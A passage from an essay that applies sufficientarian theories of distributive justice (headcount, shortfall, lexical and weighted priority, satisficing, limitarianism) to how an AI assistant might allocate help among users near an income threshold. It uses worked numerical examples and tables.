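- *Absolute individual improvement*: suppose one outcome is better than another. If one person moves to the top of the scale in the better outcome, and to any level at all in the other, the outcome that was better must still be at least as good.

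The total-shortfall rule satisfies the first three axioms but, unlike the headcount rule, violates absolute individual improvement. On total shortfall, 9 for A and 7 for B is better than 10 for A and 2 for B. If B instead has 20 (the top of the scale) when A has 9, and 10 when A has 10, the total shortfalls are 1 and 0. The ranking therefore reverses, which the axiom doesn't allow. But the reversal seems right, because B's large shortfall was the reason for leaving A one unit short, and B no longer has a shortfall. Anyone who agrees can reject both the axiom and the headcount rule.

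Alcantud and colleagues also derive the headcount rule from *noninterference*, an axiom with a more appealing source. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's principle that society should interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. The axiom applies when one person's level rises in both of two outcomes, or falls in both, and nobody else's changes. If that person is then better off in the outcome society preferred before the change, society must not switch to preferring the other. Noninterference can replace both monotonicity and absolute individual improvement.

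Noninterference is not harmless when someone else is still short. On total shortfall, 9 for A and 7 for B is better than 10 for A and 2 for B. If B then rises to 10.5 in the first outcome and to 10 in the second, noninterference rules out preferring 10 and 10 to 9 and 10.5, even though A needs the extra unit and B can easily spare half of one.

They point out that readers can use the axioms to reject the headcount rule, which they are not trying to defend. They also show that it conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton principle, an old idea in economics that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse, as long as the two don't swap places. In their example, on a scale of 100 with a threshold of 50, one person is at 62.5 and another is at 0. Moving 25 points from the first to the second leaves them at 37.5 and 25. Nobody now has enough, so the headcount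 rule treats the transfer as making things worse, even though the total shortfall drops from 50 to 37.5.

Lowering the threshold reduces this problem, but the rule then leaves out more of what happens to people above the threshold. Raising it has the opposite effect. One possible response is to count at two thresholds, starting with the lower one. With thresholds of 5 and 10, the assistant would help B, who would cross the lower one. But it would still help someone at 4.9 who could reach 5 rather than someone at 1 who could reach only 4.

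### A threshold that follows from other assumptions

One of Alcantud and colleagues' axioms contains a threshold, but none of Chambers and Ye's does. Chambers and Ye assume that the ranking of outcomes is complete and consistent, that it doesn't matter which person gets which bundle of goods, and that separability holds. Their distinctive axiom, *sufficientarian judgment*, applies when everyone starts with the same bundle. If changing one person's bundle makes society worse off, no change to another person's bundle can make up any part of the loss.

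There can therefore be only two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three, good, middling and poor, and everyone began with a middling one. Moving one person to a poor bundle makes society worse off, so by sufficientarian judgment nothing that happens to anyone else can now improve matters. But if a good bundle is better than a middling one, separability implies that moving a second person from middling to good is an improvement, whatever the first person has. This contradiction rules out a third grade. With only two grades, outcomes can be ranked only by how many people have the better one, which is the headcount rule.

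The proof shows that some set of bundles counts as enough, but not which set. It would work equally well if enough meant $2,400 a month or $24,000. It also relies on the demanding axiom that one person's loss makes everyone else's gains worthless.

Chambers and Ye also consider a milder axiom, under which another person's gain can make up part of the loss but never all of it. For two people, this leads to a very different rule called leximin, which compares outcomes by the position of the worst-off person and considers the next worst off only to break a tie. Under leximin, the assistant would help B, whom the earlier rule passes over, even if she could gain only a tenth of a unit and A could gain a whole one.

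*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* separates deciding who has enough from ranking the outcomes for everybody, two tasks that the headcount rule combines. A grading rule gives each person a 1 if she has enough and a 0 if she doesn't. If having more never lowers a person's grade, and the grade doesn't depend on who she is or what others have, the rule must amount to a threshold or a list of alternative thresholds, even though none of these properties assumes one.

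Those properties don't require ranking outcomes by adding up the 1s. The paper also defines rankings based on how far people are from having enough. One adds up the distances, and another compares the largest distance first, then the next largest. Both favour helping B. The largest remaining shortfall would be 3 if the assistant helped her and 8 if it didn't. An assistant can therefore use the grades to decide when to stop helping a user and the distances to decide whom to help next. Most of the objections to the headcount rule are then irrelevant to whether to have a threshold.

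People may still disagree about the threshold because it affects their place in the queue. If it were 7 instead of 10, even the headcount rule would favour B, since A would already have enough and B could reach 7. The paper shows that an odd number of voters can choose a threshold by simple majority without anyone gaining by misstating her view. This holds if each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, which may not be true of someone who cares only about getting help.

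### Priority over people who have enough

An assistant may also have to choose between a user below the threshold and one above it. Crisp tests his compassion principle with a case where the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and a group of people are at 26. A benefactor can raise either the person at 22 to 24 or everyone in the group to 100. On his principle, the benefactor should help the one person, however large the group, even though that person still won't have enough.

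Crisp replies that this is less implausible than it looks, because compassion ends at the threshold. He thinks there is a special reason to help the person at 22 that doesn't apply to helping anyone at 26. That may be true, but it shows only that the person at 22 has an extra claim, not why that claim outweighs *any* number of gains of 74 units.

Crisp is much less tolerant of a similar result elsewhere in the paper. To test the view that the single worst-off person always comes first, he imagines one person at 8.9 and 1,000 people at 9.1, all in serious pain. On that view, giving the one person a chocolate, which raises her to 9, takes precedence over raising the 1,000 to 100. Crisp finds this almost as absurd as levelling down. His own principle avoids it, because everyone is below the threshold and a chocolate is trivial. But if the 1,000 people were just above the threshold, and the one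 person were given something slightly better than a chocolate, his principle would work the same way as the view he rejects.

The number of people who would benefit also causes problems below the threshold. Crisp imagines one person at level 1 in a torture chamber and several thousand people at level 20 with migraines. Releasing the one person would raise her to 20, and treating the migraines would raise each sufferer to 21. If benefits are measured by how much they reduce the square of each person's shortfall from a threshold of 25, the release is worth 551 and each migraine treatment 9, so treating 62 migraines would outweigh the release. Crisp answers that his principle leaves the weights open, and that it could give so much weight to the size of a benefit that the tortured person comes first. But a rule that only adds up weighted gains can't guarantee this for every number of migraines,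 however steep the weights. To guarantee it, he would have to limit how far small benefits can add up.

In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) study absolute priority when the number of people can change. They add a critical level, the level of well-being at which an extra person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and allow it to differ from the threshold. But if the critical level is constant, people below the threshold have absolute priority, and an outcome improves whenever someone gains and nobody loses, then the critical level can't be lower than the threshold. Adding a person who won't have enough therefore makes the outcome worse, even if she would be glad to be alive.

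A developer that adds up shortfalls only among its users scores each new user as though signing up had brought them into existence. Suppose a new user is $700 a month short and the assistant can raise her monthly income by $300. The recorded total shortfall rises by $400, although she is better off and nobody is worse off. The developer could improve its score by turning her away. It can remove this incentive by counting everyone who is eligible, whether or not they have signed up.

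### Knight's objection and the weighted alternative

In *Enough is too much*, Knight (2021) accepts for the sake of argument that a morally important threshold exists but rejects lexical priority. He sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever matters and argues that lexical priority demands too much in four ways.

One problem with lexical priority is that it ignores the size of benefits above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, and the choice is between 200 for one person and 99 for another, or 100 for each. Lexical priority requires 100 for each, so a gain of one unit for the person at 99 outweighs a gain of a hundred for the other. The declining value of extra income does not necessarily remove this problem when the benefits are money. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as Killingsworth found for average happiness, and the threshold is $2,400, going from $2,400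 to $4,800 is still worth about 69 times as much as going from $2,376 to $2,400.

Another objection concerns the number of people who benefit. Suppose ten people could have 200 each while an eleventh has 99, or all eleven could have 100. With the threshold at 100, the rule favours the second outcome, and it would still do so if the ten were ten billion. To show that people accept trade-offs of this kind, Knight describes an airport that could replace a shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would get shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but the building work would probably cause a handful of serious injuries that an overhaul of the old terminal would avoid. He thinks building the new terminal is permissible. The example is persuasive about risk but less so about priority, because nobody knows in advance which workers will be hurt, whereas an assistant usually knows which user it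 is leaving at 99.

Knight also objects that lexical priority ignores what people deserve. Suppose one group works hard at useful jobs and deserves 200 each, while the other burns down its own houses and deserves 90. If the only options are to give them 200 and 99 respectively, or 100 and 200, lexical priority requires the second. A designer might accept this as a point about justice and still leave desert out of the rule, because an assistant would have to judge its users from things like bank records. Those would show that someone's savings had disappeared, but not that she had spent them on her brother's medical bills.

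His remaining case concerns inequality among people who have enough. With lexical priority, 300, 100 and 100 is better than 200, 200 and 99, because the third person reaches the threshold only in the first. This is true even if the rule also promotes equality above the threshold, since that part applies only when no one below the threshold can gain. In a service with a million users, another hour could nearly always help someone below the threshold a little, so users above it might never get any help.

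Crisp could reply that going from 99 to 100 is a trivial benefit, which his principle doesn't cover. Knight answers that a benefit only slightly larger would then count as non-trivial and outweigh every possible gain above the threshold. He adds that several thresholds make the problem worse, because a tiny shortfall in any one good triggers the priority. Under Ines's three thresholds, for example, a user with plenty of income and savings who lacked only her tenth job opening would come before everyone who had reached all three.

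These objections still apply to a stopping rule that doesn't use the word "priority". The rule gives no weight to gains above the threshold, so an assistant with one hour to spend would make the same choice about 99 and 200. The designers would have to defend that choice by the limits of the assistant's job, because the benefits don't support it.

Knight leaves open weighted sufficientarianism, on which gains below the threshold count for more than gains above it, but not infinitely more. He warns that this doesn't automatically solve the problem. In a crude version, each unit below the threshold is worth 101 and each unit above it is worth 1. Leaving two people with 200 and 99 then scores 20,199, while leaving them with 100 each scores 20,200, so the assistant still takes a hundred units from one person to give the other one more. Any weight above 100 gives this result, and any weight below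 100 reverses it. Even a weight of 101 is less extreme than Crisp's principle. In his example, raising one person from 22 to 24 would score 202, more than raising two people from 26 to 100 but less than raising three.

Knight points out that defenders of a full version have to choose a threshold, a formula for favouring worse-off people, and the extra weight given to reaching the threshold relative to that formula. Lexical priority at least makes the last choice unnecessary. Designers who use weights have to make it, but they can express it in terms that users can judge. At a weight of ten to one, an hour that brings Tomas $50 closer to his threshold takes priority over one that earns Ines an extra $450, but not over one that earns her an extra $550.

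## Sudden changes at the threshold

Suppose the income threshold is $20,000 a year, and an assistant serves Nadia, who has $19,999, and Owen, who has $20,000. A dollar makes no practical difference to either of them, yet a rule with a threshold can treat them very differently. The philosopher Paula Casal, whom Timmer quotes, finds it strange that people who reach a threshold "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Richard Arneson objects more generally that a small change in the morally relevant facts shouldn't produce a large change in what we ought to do. How serious this is depends on whether the abrupt change is in the value of an outcome, the weight of the next dollar, or a person's rank in the queue.

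### Jumps in value, weight and rank

The headcount rule maximizes the number of people who have enough, so value jumps at the threshold. Nadia's next dollar adds one to the count, but her earlier dollars added nothing, and more dollars for Owen won't add anything either. The assistant would therefore find one dollar for Nadia rather than $3,000 for someone who has $10,000.

If the assistant minimizes total shortfall instead, value doesn't jump at the threshold, because closing Nadia's one-dollar gap counts for exactly one dollar. But the weight of each additional dollar drops from full to zero there, so the assistant works as hard on the last $100 of a gap as on the first, and then stops. Designers could avoid the drop to zero by giving a dollar below the threshold the same weight as ten dollars above it.

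Lexical priority makes rank jump. Gains above the threshold still have some value, but the assistant considers them only to break ties.

| Rule | What jumps | $1 for Nadia, or $3,000 for someone on $10,000? | $1 for Nadia, or $3,000 for Owen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Value | Nadia | Nadia |
| Total shortfall | Weight, from full to zero | The person on $10,000 | Nadia |
| Ten-to-one weights | Weight, from ten to one | The person on $10,000 | Owen |
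| Lexical priority | Rank | The person on $10,000 | Nadia |

Total shortfall and lexical priority lead to the same choices here, since neither lets gains above the threshold outweigh gains below it, however large they are. The two rules differ once nobody is below the threshold. An assistant that minimizes total shortfall then has nothing left to do, while one that follows lexical priority resumes helping Owen.

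The assistant also has to act on recorded incomes, which are often wrong by far more than a dollar. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $500. Nadia is then about as likely to appear above the threshold as below it, so whether the assistant helps her is largely a matter of chance. A user who is really $250 short has a 31 percent chance of appearing to have enough, compared with 2 percent for a user who is $1,000 short.

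Under the total shortfall rule, such a mistake does limited damage, because a user who was $250 short misses out on $250. The damage is greater under the other rules. If the assistant follows lexical priority and underestimates Owen's income by $50, it will put a $50 gain for him ahead of a $5,000 gain for someone on $20,100. If it maximizes the headcount, it will concentrate on users who appear to be just below the threshold, some of whom will already have enough.

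### A gamble on having enough

Leila earns $18,000. If she takes extra shifts, she will certainly earn $19,000. If she leaves her job to start a cleaning business, she has a 30 percent chance of earning $20,000 and a 70 percent chance of earning $10,000.

| Aim | Extra shifts | Business | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of having enough | 0% | 30% | Business |
| Minimize expected shortfall | $1,000 | $7,000 | Extra shifts |
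| Minimize expected squared shortfall, in thousands | 1 | 70 | Extra shifts |

An assistant that maximized her chance of having enough would advise her to quit, although the business would bring in only $13,000 on average. It would give the same advice if the business had a 1 percent chance of success, because the extra shifts cannot get her to $20,000. If it minimized expected shortfall, it would recommend the business only if the chance of success were above 90 percent. If it minimized the expected squared shortfall, the chance would have to be above 99 percent.

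If a thousand users in Leila's position followed the first assistant's advice, about 300 would end up with $20,000 and about 700 with $10,000. If they worked the extra shifts instead, all of them would have $19,000. A developer that tracked only the share of users who have enough would see that share rise from zero to 30 percent under the first assistant and might conclude that it was doing well.

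The problem arises even when the odds are better than those of the business. Segall describes a patient, Agnes, who is equally likely to be at a welfare level of 0 or 11, when the threshold for having enough is 20. Treatment X would raise her by 10 if she is at 0, and treatment Y would raise her by 10 if she is at 11. X leaves her at 10 or 11, and Y leaves her at 0 or 21. Both average 10.5, but only Y offers any chance of having enough, so anyone who gives special value to crossing the threshold has to prefer it. Y does nothing for her if she is at 0. Agnes might be bold enough to choose Y anyway, but an assistant that maximized her chance of having enough would choose it for her even if she were cautious.

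### What optimizing to a cut-off does

The headcount rule also favours people near the line when the results are certain. In an example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, four poor people have $80, $100, $800 and $1,000, the poverty line is $1,100, and a policymaker has $1,000 to spend. To reduce the number of poor people, she gives $100 to the person with $1,000 and $300 to the person with $800. The remaining $600 can't lift either of the others over the line, so she has no reason to spend it under the headcount rule. If she minimized squared shortfalls, she would give the whole budget to the two poorest people, which would raise both to $590 but leave all four people poor.

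Bourguignon and Fields (1990) proved in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy* that this pattern is general. The best way to reduce the headcount is to start with the least poor and work downwards, while the best way to reduce the sum of squared shortfalls is to start with the poorest and raise them to a common level. For total shortfall, it makes no difference who gets the money as long as nobody gets more than she needs to reach the line. An assistant that minimized total shortfall would therefore choose between users only by how efficiently it could help them.

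The proof assumes that the policymaker knows everyone's income and can send any amount to anyone. Governments can't do this, and their ignorance probably protects some of the poorest people from a badly chosen target. An AI service that can read its users' bank accounts comes closer to meeting the assumption, so it could follow a bad target more exactly than a welfare office would.

Evidence from schools suggests that people do behave like this, which a theorem about the best way to lower a number can't show. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which reached Chicago's schools in 2002, schools were judged largely by how many pupils scored above a set level of proficiency. The city had introduced similar reforms in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading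 and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

Test scores don't show what teachers did in the classroom, and lessons aimed at the test might have suited average pupils better. But the required level varied between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that changing it can change which pupils teachers concentrate on, as one would expect if the cut-off caused the uneven gains. The weakest pupils may not have lost anything, but they missed a gain that others received.

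Designers who raise the threshold to be generous can end up directing help away from poorer users. If they raise it from $20,000 to $25,000 but still judge the assistant by how many users reach it, a user on $24,000 becomes one of the easiest to add to the count. Someone on $19,000, who used to be $1,000 short, is now $6,000 short and has to wait, and the poorest users are even further from the threshold than before.

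### Letting priority taper off

Squaring the shortfalls removes the jumps in value and weight. When shortfalls are measured in thousands of dollars, closing the last $1,000 of a gap lowers the square by only 1, and the last few dollars barely matter. Nadia and Owen therefore get nearly the same treatment.

The drawback appears when the assistant also counts the computing time or user effort that help requires. Suppose this adds a penalty of 2, on the same scale, for each $1,000 of help. For someone whose shortfall is *s* thousand dollars, further help reduces the squared shortfall at a rate of 2*s* per thousand dollars. This rate falls to 2, equal to the penalty, when *s* is 1. The assistant therefore stops at $19,000 and leaves every user it helps $1,000 below the level its designers consider enough.

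They could aim at $21,000, so that the assistant would stop at $20,000. But this works only if help costs 2 per thousand dollars. If helping a user in a remote village costs 8 per thousand, the assistant will stop when she has $17,000, while a user in the city whose help costs 0.2 per thousand will reach $20,900. With a full weight of, say, 10 per thousand up to a threshold of $20,000, the assistant would bring both users to $20,000. The jump in weight thus keeps differences in cost from leaving people with different amounts.

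Yitzhak Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), describes a view he calls weak sufficientarianism, on which priority tapers off in a similar way. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but this extra importance shrinks continuously to zero as the recipient approaches the threshold. Above it, a benefit of a given size matters equally whoever receives it. Prioritarians disagree only about where the extra importance reaches zero. Benbaji takes them to place that point at a perfect life.

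This differs from squaring the shortfall, because only the *extra* weight falls to zero. Suppose, for example, that the weight of a dollar is 1 plus the recipient's income shortfall in thousands of dollars. A dollar then has a weight of 11 for someone on $10,000, 2 for someone on $19,000, and 1 for Owen and everyone richer. With these weights, $3,000 for Owen easily outweighs a dollar for Nadia, as Arneson would want. But the assistant always has a reason to help Owen, so tapering priority can't serve as a stopping rule unless something else, such as the cost of the help, ends the work.

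Weak sufficientarianism is attractive because less depends on where the threshold is. Arneson objects that a person just above the threshold would have no priority over someone living in bliss. Crisp answers that a sufficientarian can raise the threshold until such cases no longer seem troubling. Benbaji finds this satisfactory for the weak view but calls it "a two-edged sword" for Crisp's own view. Once the threshold is that high, people just below it are already doing well, and it is hard to believe that a small benefit to one of them outweighs large benefits to any number of people just above.

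### Whether a smoothed rule still needs a threshold

If priority fades gradually to zero, the threshold may make little difference. Segall points out that giving some extra weight to benefits below a threshold isn't distinctively sufficientarian, because egalitarians and prioritarians would also favour the worse-off person when the benefits are equal. The views still disagree about two people both above the threshold. But a prioritarian who gave the worse-off person only a tiny extra weight at that level would make almost the same choices as a weak sufficientarian, and nobody could tell from an assistant's behaviour which of the two had designed it.

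The threshold makes a larger difference when the value of further gains also fades to zero. Suppose one assistant minimizes squared shortfall below $20,000, while another maximizes the logarithm of a user's income and has no threshold. Both subtract the cost of their help, and the table scales the second assistant's objective so that both stop at the same income when help costs 2 per thousand.

| Cost of each $1,000 of help | Squared shortfall stops at | Logarithm of income stops at |
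|---|---|---|
| 2 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| 1 | $19,500 | $38,000 |
| 0.1 | $19,950 | $380,000 |

A smooth rule can produce a stopping point without a threshold, but that point depends on the cost of help. If the cost falls to a twentieth, the second assistant keeps helping people until their income is twenty times the previous stopping point, while the first still never takes anyone past $20,000. Designers who expect AI help to become much cheaper therefore need a threshold if they want the assistant to keep stopping at roughly the same level.

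### Prospect utilitarianism

Chung's prospect utilitarianism is also continuous, but its curve gets steeper as a person approaches the threshold from below and flattens out as she rises above it.

In a simple version, a person below the threshold scores minus twice the square root of her shortfall in dollars, and a person above it scores the square root of her surplus. Nadia scores −2 and Owen scores 0. Giving Nadia her missing dollar counts as much as giving $199 to someone on $10,000, or $4 to Owen. The curve has no break, but Nadia still has a large advantage over a much poorer user. A gentler curve would reduce this advantage without reversing it. A continuous curve therefore doesn't guarantee what Arneson asked for, because it can be so steep near the threshold that small differences between people still have large effects.

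Bourguignon and Fields's theorem also covers measures that add up the square roots of shortfalls, or any other power below one. For all of them, the best policy starts with the least poor. With the four poor people in *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a policymaker using the square-root measure would spend the first $400 exactly as she would under the headcount. She would then use the remaining $600 to raise the person on $100 to $700, and the person on $80 would get nothing.

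The curve also makes some gambles attractive. Leila's business is still a bad idea, because its expected score is −140 and the extra shifts score about −63. But if failure would leave her with the $18,000 she has now, the business would score −62.6 and the shifts −63.2, even though the business would bring in $400 less on average.

Weak sufficientarianism and prospect utilitarianism both avoid a sudden change at the threshold, but they direct help to different people. Tapering suits income, while a curve that steepens near the threshold suits a medicine that works only if someone takes the full course.

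### When the benefit is all or nothing

*Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers* (Fields and Bourguignon, 1997) defends a jump in value at the poverty line by treating being poor and being poorer as separate losses. Fields and Bourguignon start from Adam Smith's remark that a respectable day-labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. On their reading, a man who can almost afford the shirt is as ashamed as one who can't come close. They therefore add a fixed loss for everyone below the line to a loss that grows with the shortfall. Users of the measure have to choose the size of the fixed loss.

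Suppose one user's income is $1,000 below the threshold, another's is $10,000 below it, and the assistant can add $1,000 to one of their incomes. If each person's loss is the square of their shortfall in thousands of dollars, helping the first user reduces the total loss by 1 and helping the second reduces it by 19. If everyone below the threshold also incurs a fixed loss of 50, helping the first user reduces the total by 51, because that user reaches the threshold. The assistant should help the first user if the fixed loss is more than 18. If it has $2,000 and the fixed loss is 50, it should give $1,000 to each user. Fields and Bourguignon prove that, among measures that add up a separate loss for each person and favour the poorest below the threshold, only those with a jump at the threshold can recommend splitting a budget in this way.

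A person either has the shirt or doesn't, but a small shortfall in income rarely has such an abrupt effect. A labourer who is a penny below the poverty line can buy the shirt and eat slightly less. A small shortfall causes a sudden, large loss only where a person needs something that she can't buy in part, put off, or pay for by saving on other things.

Benbaji thinks that well-being itself changes abruptly at certain points, and his own view has several thresholds, with a jump in priority at each. In one of his cases, a man just above −30 on a scale of well-being will fall to −31 without treatment and lose the mental capacities that make him a person. The same resources could raise someone else from −25 to −20. Benbaji expects most people to help the first man, although the second would gain more. If the first man's capacities were safe, he would have no special claim. Benbaji suggests that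 philosophers expect priority to change smoothly because they describe people's lives with numbers, and a drop from −30 to −31 looks like any other one-point drop.

One could reply that losing one's personhood is an enormous loss, so a scale that records it as about one unit is a bad scale. Benbaji considers a similar reply about pain, that a utilitarian could give the pain a larger negative number. He allows that this is possible but thinks it misses how continuous the scale from pain to pleasure is. A designer doesn't have to settle this, because on either view the assistant should treat the loss as very serious.

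More ordinary cliffs come from institutions. If Leila's right to stay in the country depended on earning $20,000, earning $19,000 would not secure it, and the business might be her best plan after all. A deposit on a flat and a professional licence work the same way. In such cases the assistant should maximize her chance of getting what she needs, provided she accepts the risk.

The designers also have to ask who benefits when someone crosses the threshold. Segall mentions battlefield triage, in which medics treat soldiers who can soon return to the fight before the most severely wounded. That threshold is real, but it mainly serves the army. Likewise, meeting a target for the share of users with enough may help a developer's reputation more than it helps a user who is $50 short.

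A sudden change at a threshold can look gradual to someone who doesn't know where the threshold is. Suppose landlords in Leila's town reject applicants below a certain income, and their cut-offs are spread evenly between $19,000 and $21,000. Each extra $100 in that range then opens up another 5 percent of the flats, and nothing special happens at $20,000. If the cut-off is instead a published visa rule, the assistant knows the cut-off but may still be wrong about her income. Given the measurement errors described earlier, it should aim for a recorded income of about $21,000, which leaves roughly a 2 percent chance that her true income is below the cut-off.

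## What the AI does for people who already have enough

How much a wrong income record harms a user depends on what her assistant does once it classifies her as having enough. Stopping could mean anything from waiting until she asks for help to closing her account.

### Four ways to stop

Helen, an invented accountant, takes home $6,000 a month, has two years of savings and could find another job within weeks. Before her pay review, she asks her assistant to help her negotiate a raise of $600 a month.

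If stopping means taking no initiative, the assistant won't tell someone who already has enough that other firms pay more. But if she asks for help negotiating her pay, it will look up salaries, draft her case and rehearse the meeting with her as thoroughly as it would for anyone.

If stopping means giving Helen lower priority, users below the threshold come first, though the assistant might have raised the subject unprompted in a week with little demand. Suppose the service has 100 hours of computing time before Thursday and users below the threshold need 97 of them. Helen and everyone else above the threshold share the other three. If her turn doesn't come until Friday, the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

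An assistant that helps with any goal except increasing her means would decline the salary request but still plan her holiday. An assistant that refuses all help would decline both requests, much as a charity might close a client's file once the client has found work.

Helping only with other goals is the hardest of these to apply, because means are useful for almost any plan. Helen may want the $600 so that her father can move to a better care home. If the assistant instead finds him an equally good home that costs $600 less, she gains just as much, even though she asked only for help with her father. She might want a French course for a holiday or for a promotion. The assistant would have to judge her motives, and she would soon learn to mention only the ones that get her help.

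The assistant can combine taking no initiative with giving lower priority by waiting for Helen to ask and then putting her request behind those of people who have less.

### Inequality among people who have enough

Ines at $2,450, Helen at $6,000 and a property investor at $40,000 a month all have enough by the $2,400 threshold. Under the negative thesis, the differences between them don't matter to justice. In "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007), Paula Casal objected that this thesis gives no weight to inequalities above the threshold, however large they are. She didn't deny that it is important for people to reach a threshold.

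Liam Shields, a political philosopher, has a similar complaint about policies that take more from the worse off than from the better off. Suppose a public AI service needs another $40 a month and can charge either Ines or the investor. Ines would still have $2,410, so both would have enough whoever paid. A defender of the negative thesis can call charging Ines unkind or unpopular, but not unjust. Raising the threshold would help with this case, but the assistant would have far more to do before it stopped.

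A stopping rule can also add to these inequalities. If the assistant refuses to help anyone above the threshold, the investor hires an accountant instead, while Ines goes without help.

Shields keeps the positive thesis and replaces the negative one with the shift thesis. He holds that when a person reaches the threshold, the marginal weight of our reasons for benefiting her further has a "discontinuity" in its rate of change. The marginal weight is how much it matters to give someone the next unit, and its rate of change is how quickly that weight falls as the person gets better off. The table uses illustrative numbers to show three ways the weight of another dollar could depend on yearly income, with a threshold of $20,000.

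| View | $18,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth priority | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Shift thesis | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No weight above the threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the weight declines smoothly, with no change in pattern at $20,000. In the second, it falls by 1 for each additional $1,000 below the threshold and by 0.05 for each additional $1,000 above it. The weight itself never jumps, as with Benbaji's tapering weights.

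Taken literally, the thesis is very weak, since a decline that slowed only slightly at $20,000 would satisfy it. The thesis is interesting only if the change is large, and Shields's definition sets no minimum size.

The weight in the second row is still positive above the threshold, which supports giving Helen lower priority, but not leaving the assistant idle when it could help her without making anyone else worse off.

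The thesis also leaves open how to choose between people who all have enough, and Shields calls it compatible with many principles for doing so. A designer who wanted the largest total gain would give a spare hour to the investor, while one who favoured the worse off would give it to Ines. An assistant that keeps helping people above the threshold therefore needs a second rule for choosing between them.

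### Indifference and agnosticism

Shields declines to choose that second rule. In *Why not More Equality?*, Pierre-Étienne Vandamme uses this to distinguish indifference to inequalities above the threshold from agnosticism about them. People who are indifferent believe these inequalities aren't unjust, while agnostics either don't know whether they are or withhold judgement. Frankfurt was indifferent, and Vandamme reads Shields as agnostic.

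Vandamme distrusts some sources of indifference. Crisp suggested that envy lies behind some objections to inequality, but a judgement that begins in envy can still be correct. Indifference can also come from self-interest, because someone who already has more than enough, and would keep it if everyone else had enough, has an interest in believing that enough is all that justice requires. Vandamme makes this point about professional philosophers, but it seems at least as relevant to well-paid software engineers choosing a threshold for hotel cleaners.

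Vandamme sees more respectable practical motives for agnosticism. Deprivation is urgent, citizens may agree more readily on a decent minimum than on equality, and a principle of sufficiency makes clear whom to help. All three apply to an AI service. Its developer can say that it is starting with people who have too little, and that legislators, not a software company, should decide how much inequality to allow among everyone else.

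But the developer can't remain agnostic for long if the assistant answers requests from people who have enough. When Ines and the investor both want the last free hour, serving whoever wrote first is a way of distributing help, and it favours people with time to write. Vandamme similarly argues that in rich societies, many public services would lie above most sufficiency thresholds and still raise questions of justice. He also thinks agnosticism yields only a partial theory, because the reasons for focusing on deprivation don't show that the remaining inequalities are fair.

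### When more would cost nothing

The case for an AI to stop helping people who already have enough is easiest to accept when further help would take time that someone else needs. Situations where further help would take nothing from anyone test whether having enough is itself a reason to stop.

In "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when the agent could have done better. One of his examples is a hotel manager who offers a free cabin to a poor family stranded outside in a broken-down car. She goes through her list of cabins until she reaches one that is in good repair and large enough, without checking whether there is a nicer one further down. Slote thinks she has acted well, and most people would agree.

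Slote defended the same attitude towards one's own good. Someone who has had a decent lunch may leave a free snack he would enjoy in the office refrigerator because he is fine as he is. Slote denied that his choice has to rest on a hidden calculation about calories or dinner.

The hotel example is persuasive partly because searching takes effort. In his 1984 reply to Slote, Philip Pettit accepted that a person can sensibly stop looking once she has found something good enough, but he objected to choosing the worse of two options when both are in view and nothing counts against the better one. If the manager had the keys to two free cabins in her hand and knowingly gave the family the shabbier one, we would want to know why.

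Suppose that Helen, who already has enough, asks an AI to complete her tax return, and it notices a box that would bring her a refund of $240. An assistant that answers requests should still tick the box, since she asked for a competent return. The case is harder if the AI notices, while booking her a dentist appointment, that her employer will match an extra pension contribution only until Friday. She hasn't asked about pensions, but telling her would take only one sentence.

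Slote's snack example doesn't justify silence here, because the man turns down his own snack, whereas an assistant that keeps quiet turns down Helen's money for her, and she never finds out that she had a choice. A sensible version of "no initiative" would therefore have the assistant stop looking for further gains but not require it to conceal those it comes across. It would also need some limit on messages, such as a monthly list if Helen asks for one, since software that reads all her mail could come across fifty small savings a week, and fifty messages would take up her time and attention.

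Ben Bradley raised a more damaging problem in "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006). If an act is permissible whenever its outcome is good enough, an agent may prevent a better outcome as long as the result is still good enough. Bradley formulated several versions of the theory and argued that they all permit this.

If Helen's contract gives her a 3 percent rise each January unless she returns a form waiving it, the assistant that handles her paperwork could send in the form. She would lose $180 a month for no reason and still have far more than enough. An instruction to bring about any state of affairs in which Helen has enough would permit this. A stopping rule only ends the assistant's efforts to increase her means, so it doesn't require the waiver, but it doesn't forbid it either. Designers therefore need a separate prohibition on making users worse off.

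Under that prohibition, it matters a great deal whether the assistant is withholding a benefit or taking one away, and the blank box on the tax return could be either. Designers can avoid the dispute by requiring the assistant to do competent work on whatever task the user sets, including the parts that make her richer.

Some satisficers try to escape Bradley's objection by allowing a person to do less than the best only when doing better would require a sacrifice. Bradley argued that these versions fail too. Even if they succeeded, they would fit an AI badly. The usual reason for satisficing is to make morality's demands bearable, but an AI sacrifices nothing by helping further, at least if it has no interests of its own. Only the computing time, user attention or losses to third parties involved in further help could justify its stopping, and in many cases these are close to zero.

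### Enough and too much

Refusing Helen would be easier to defend if she had too much. Limitarianism, which Ingrid Robeyns named and defended in "Having Too Much" (2017), sets an upper limit on how much wealth anyone may have. Robeyns argued that great fortunes threaten political equality and that the money could meet other people's urgent needs. She placed the limit above what a person needs for a flourishing life.

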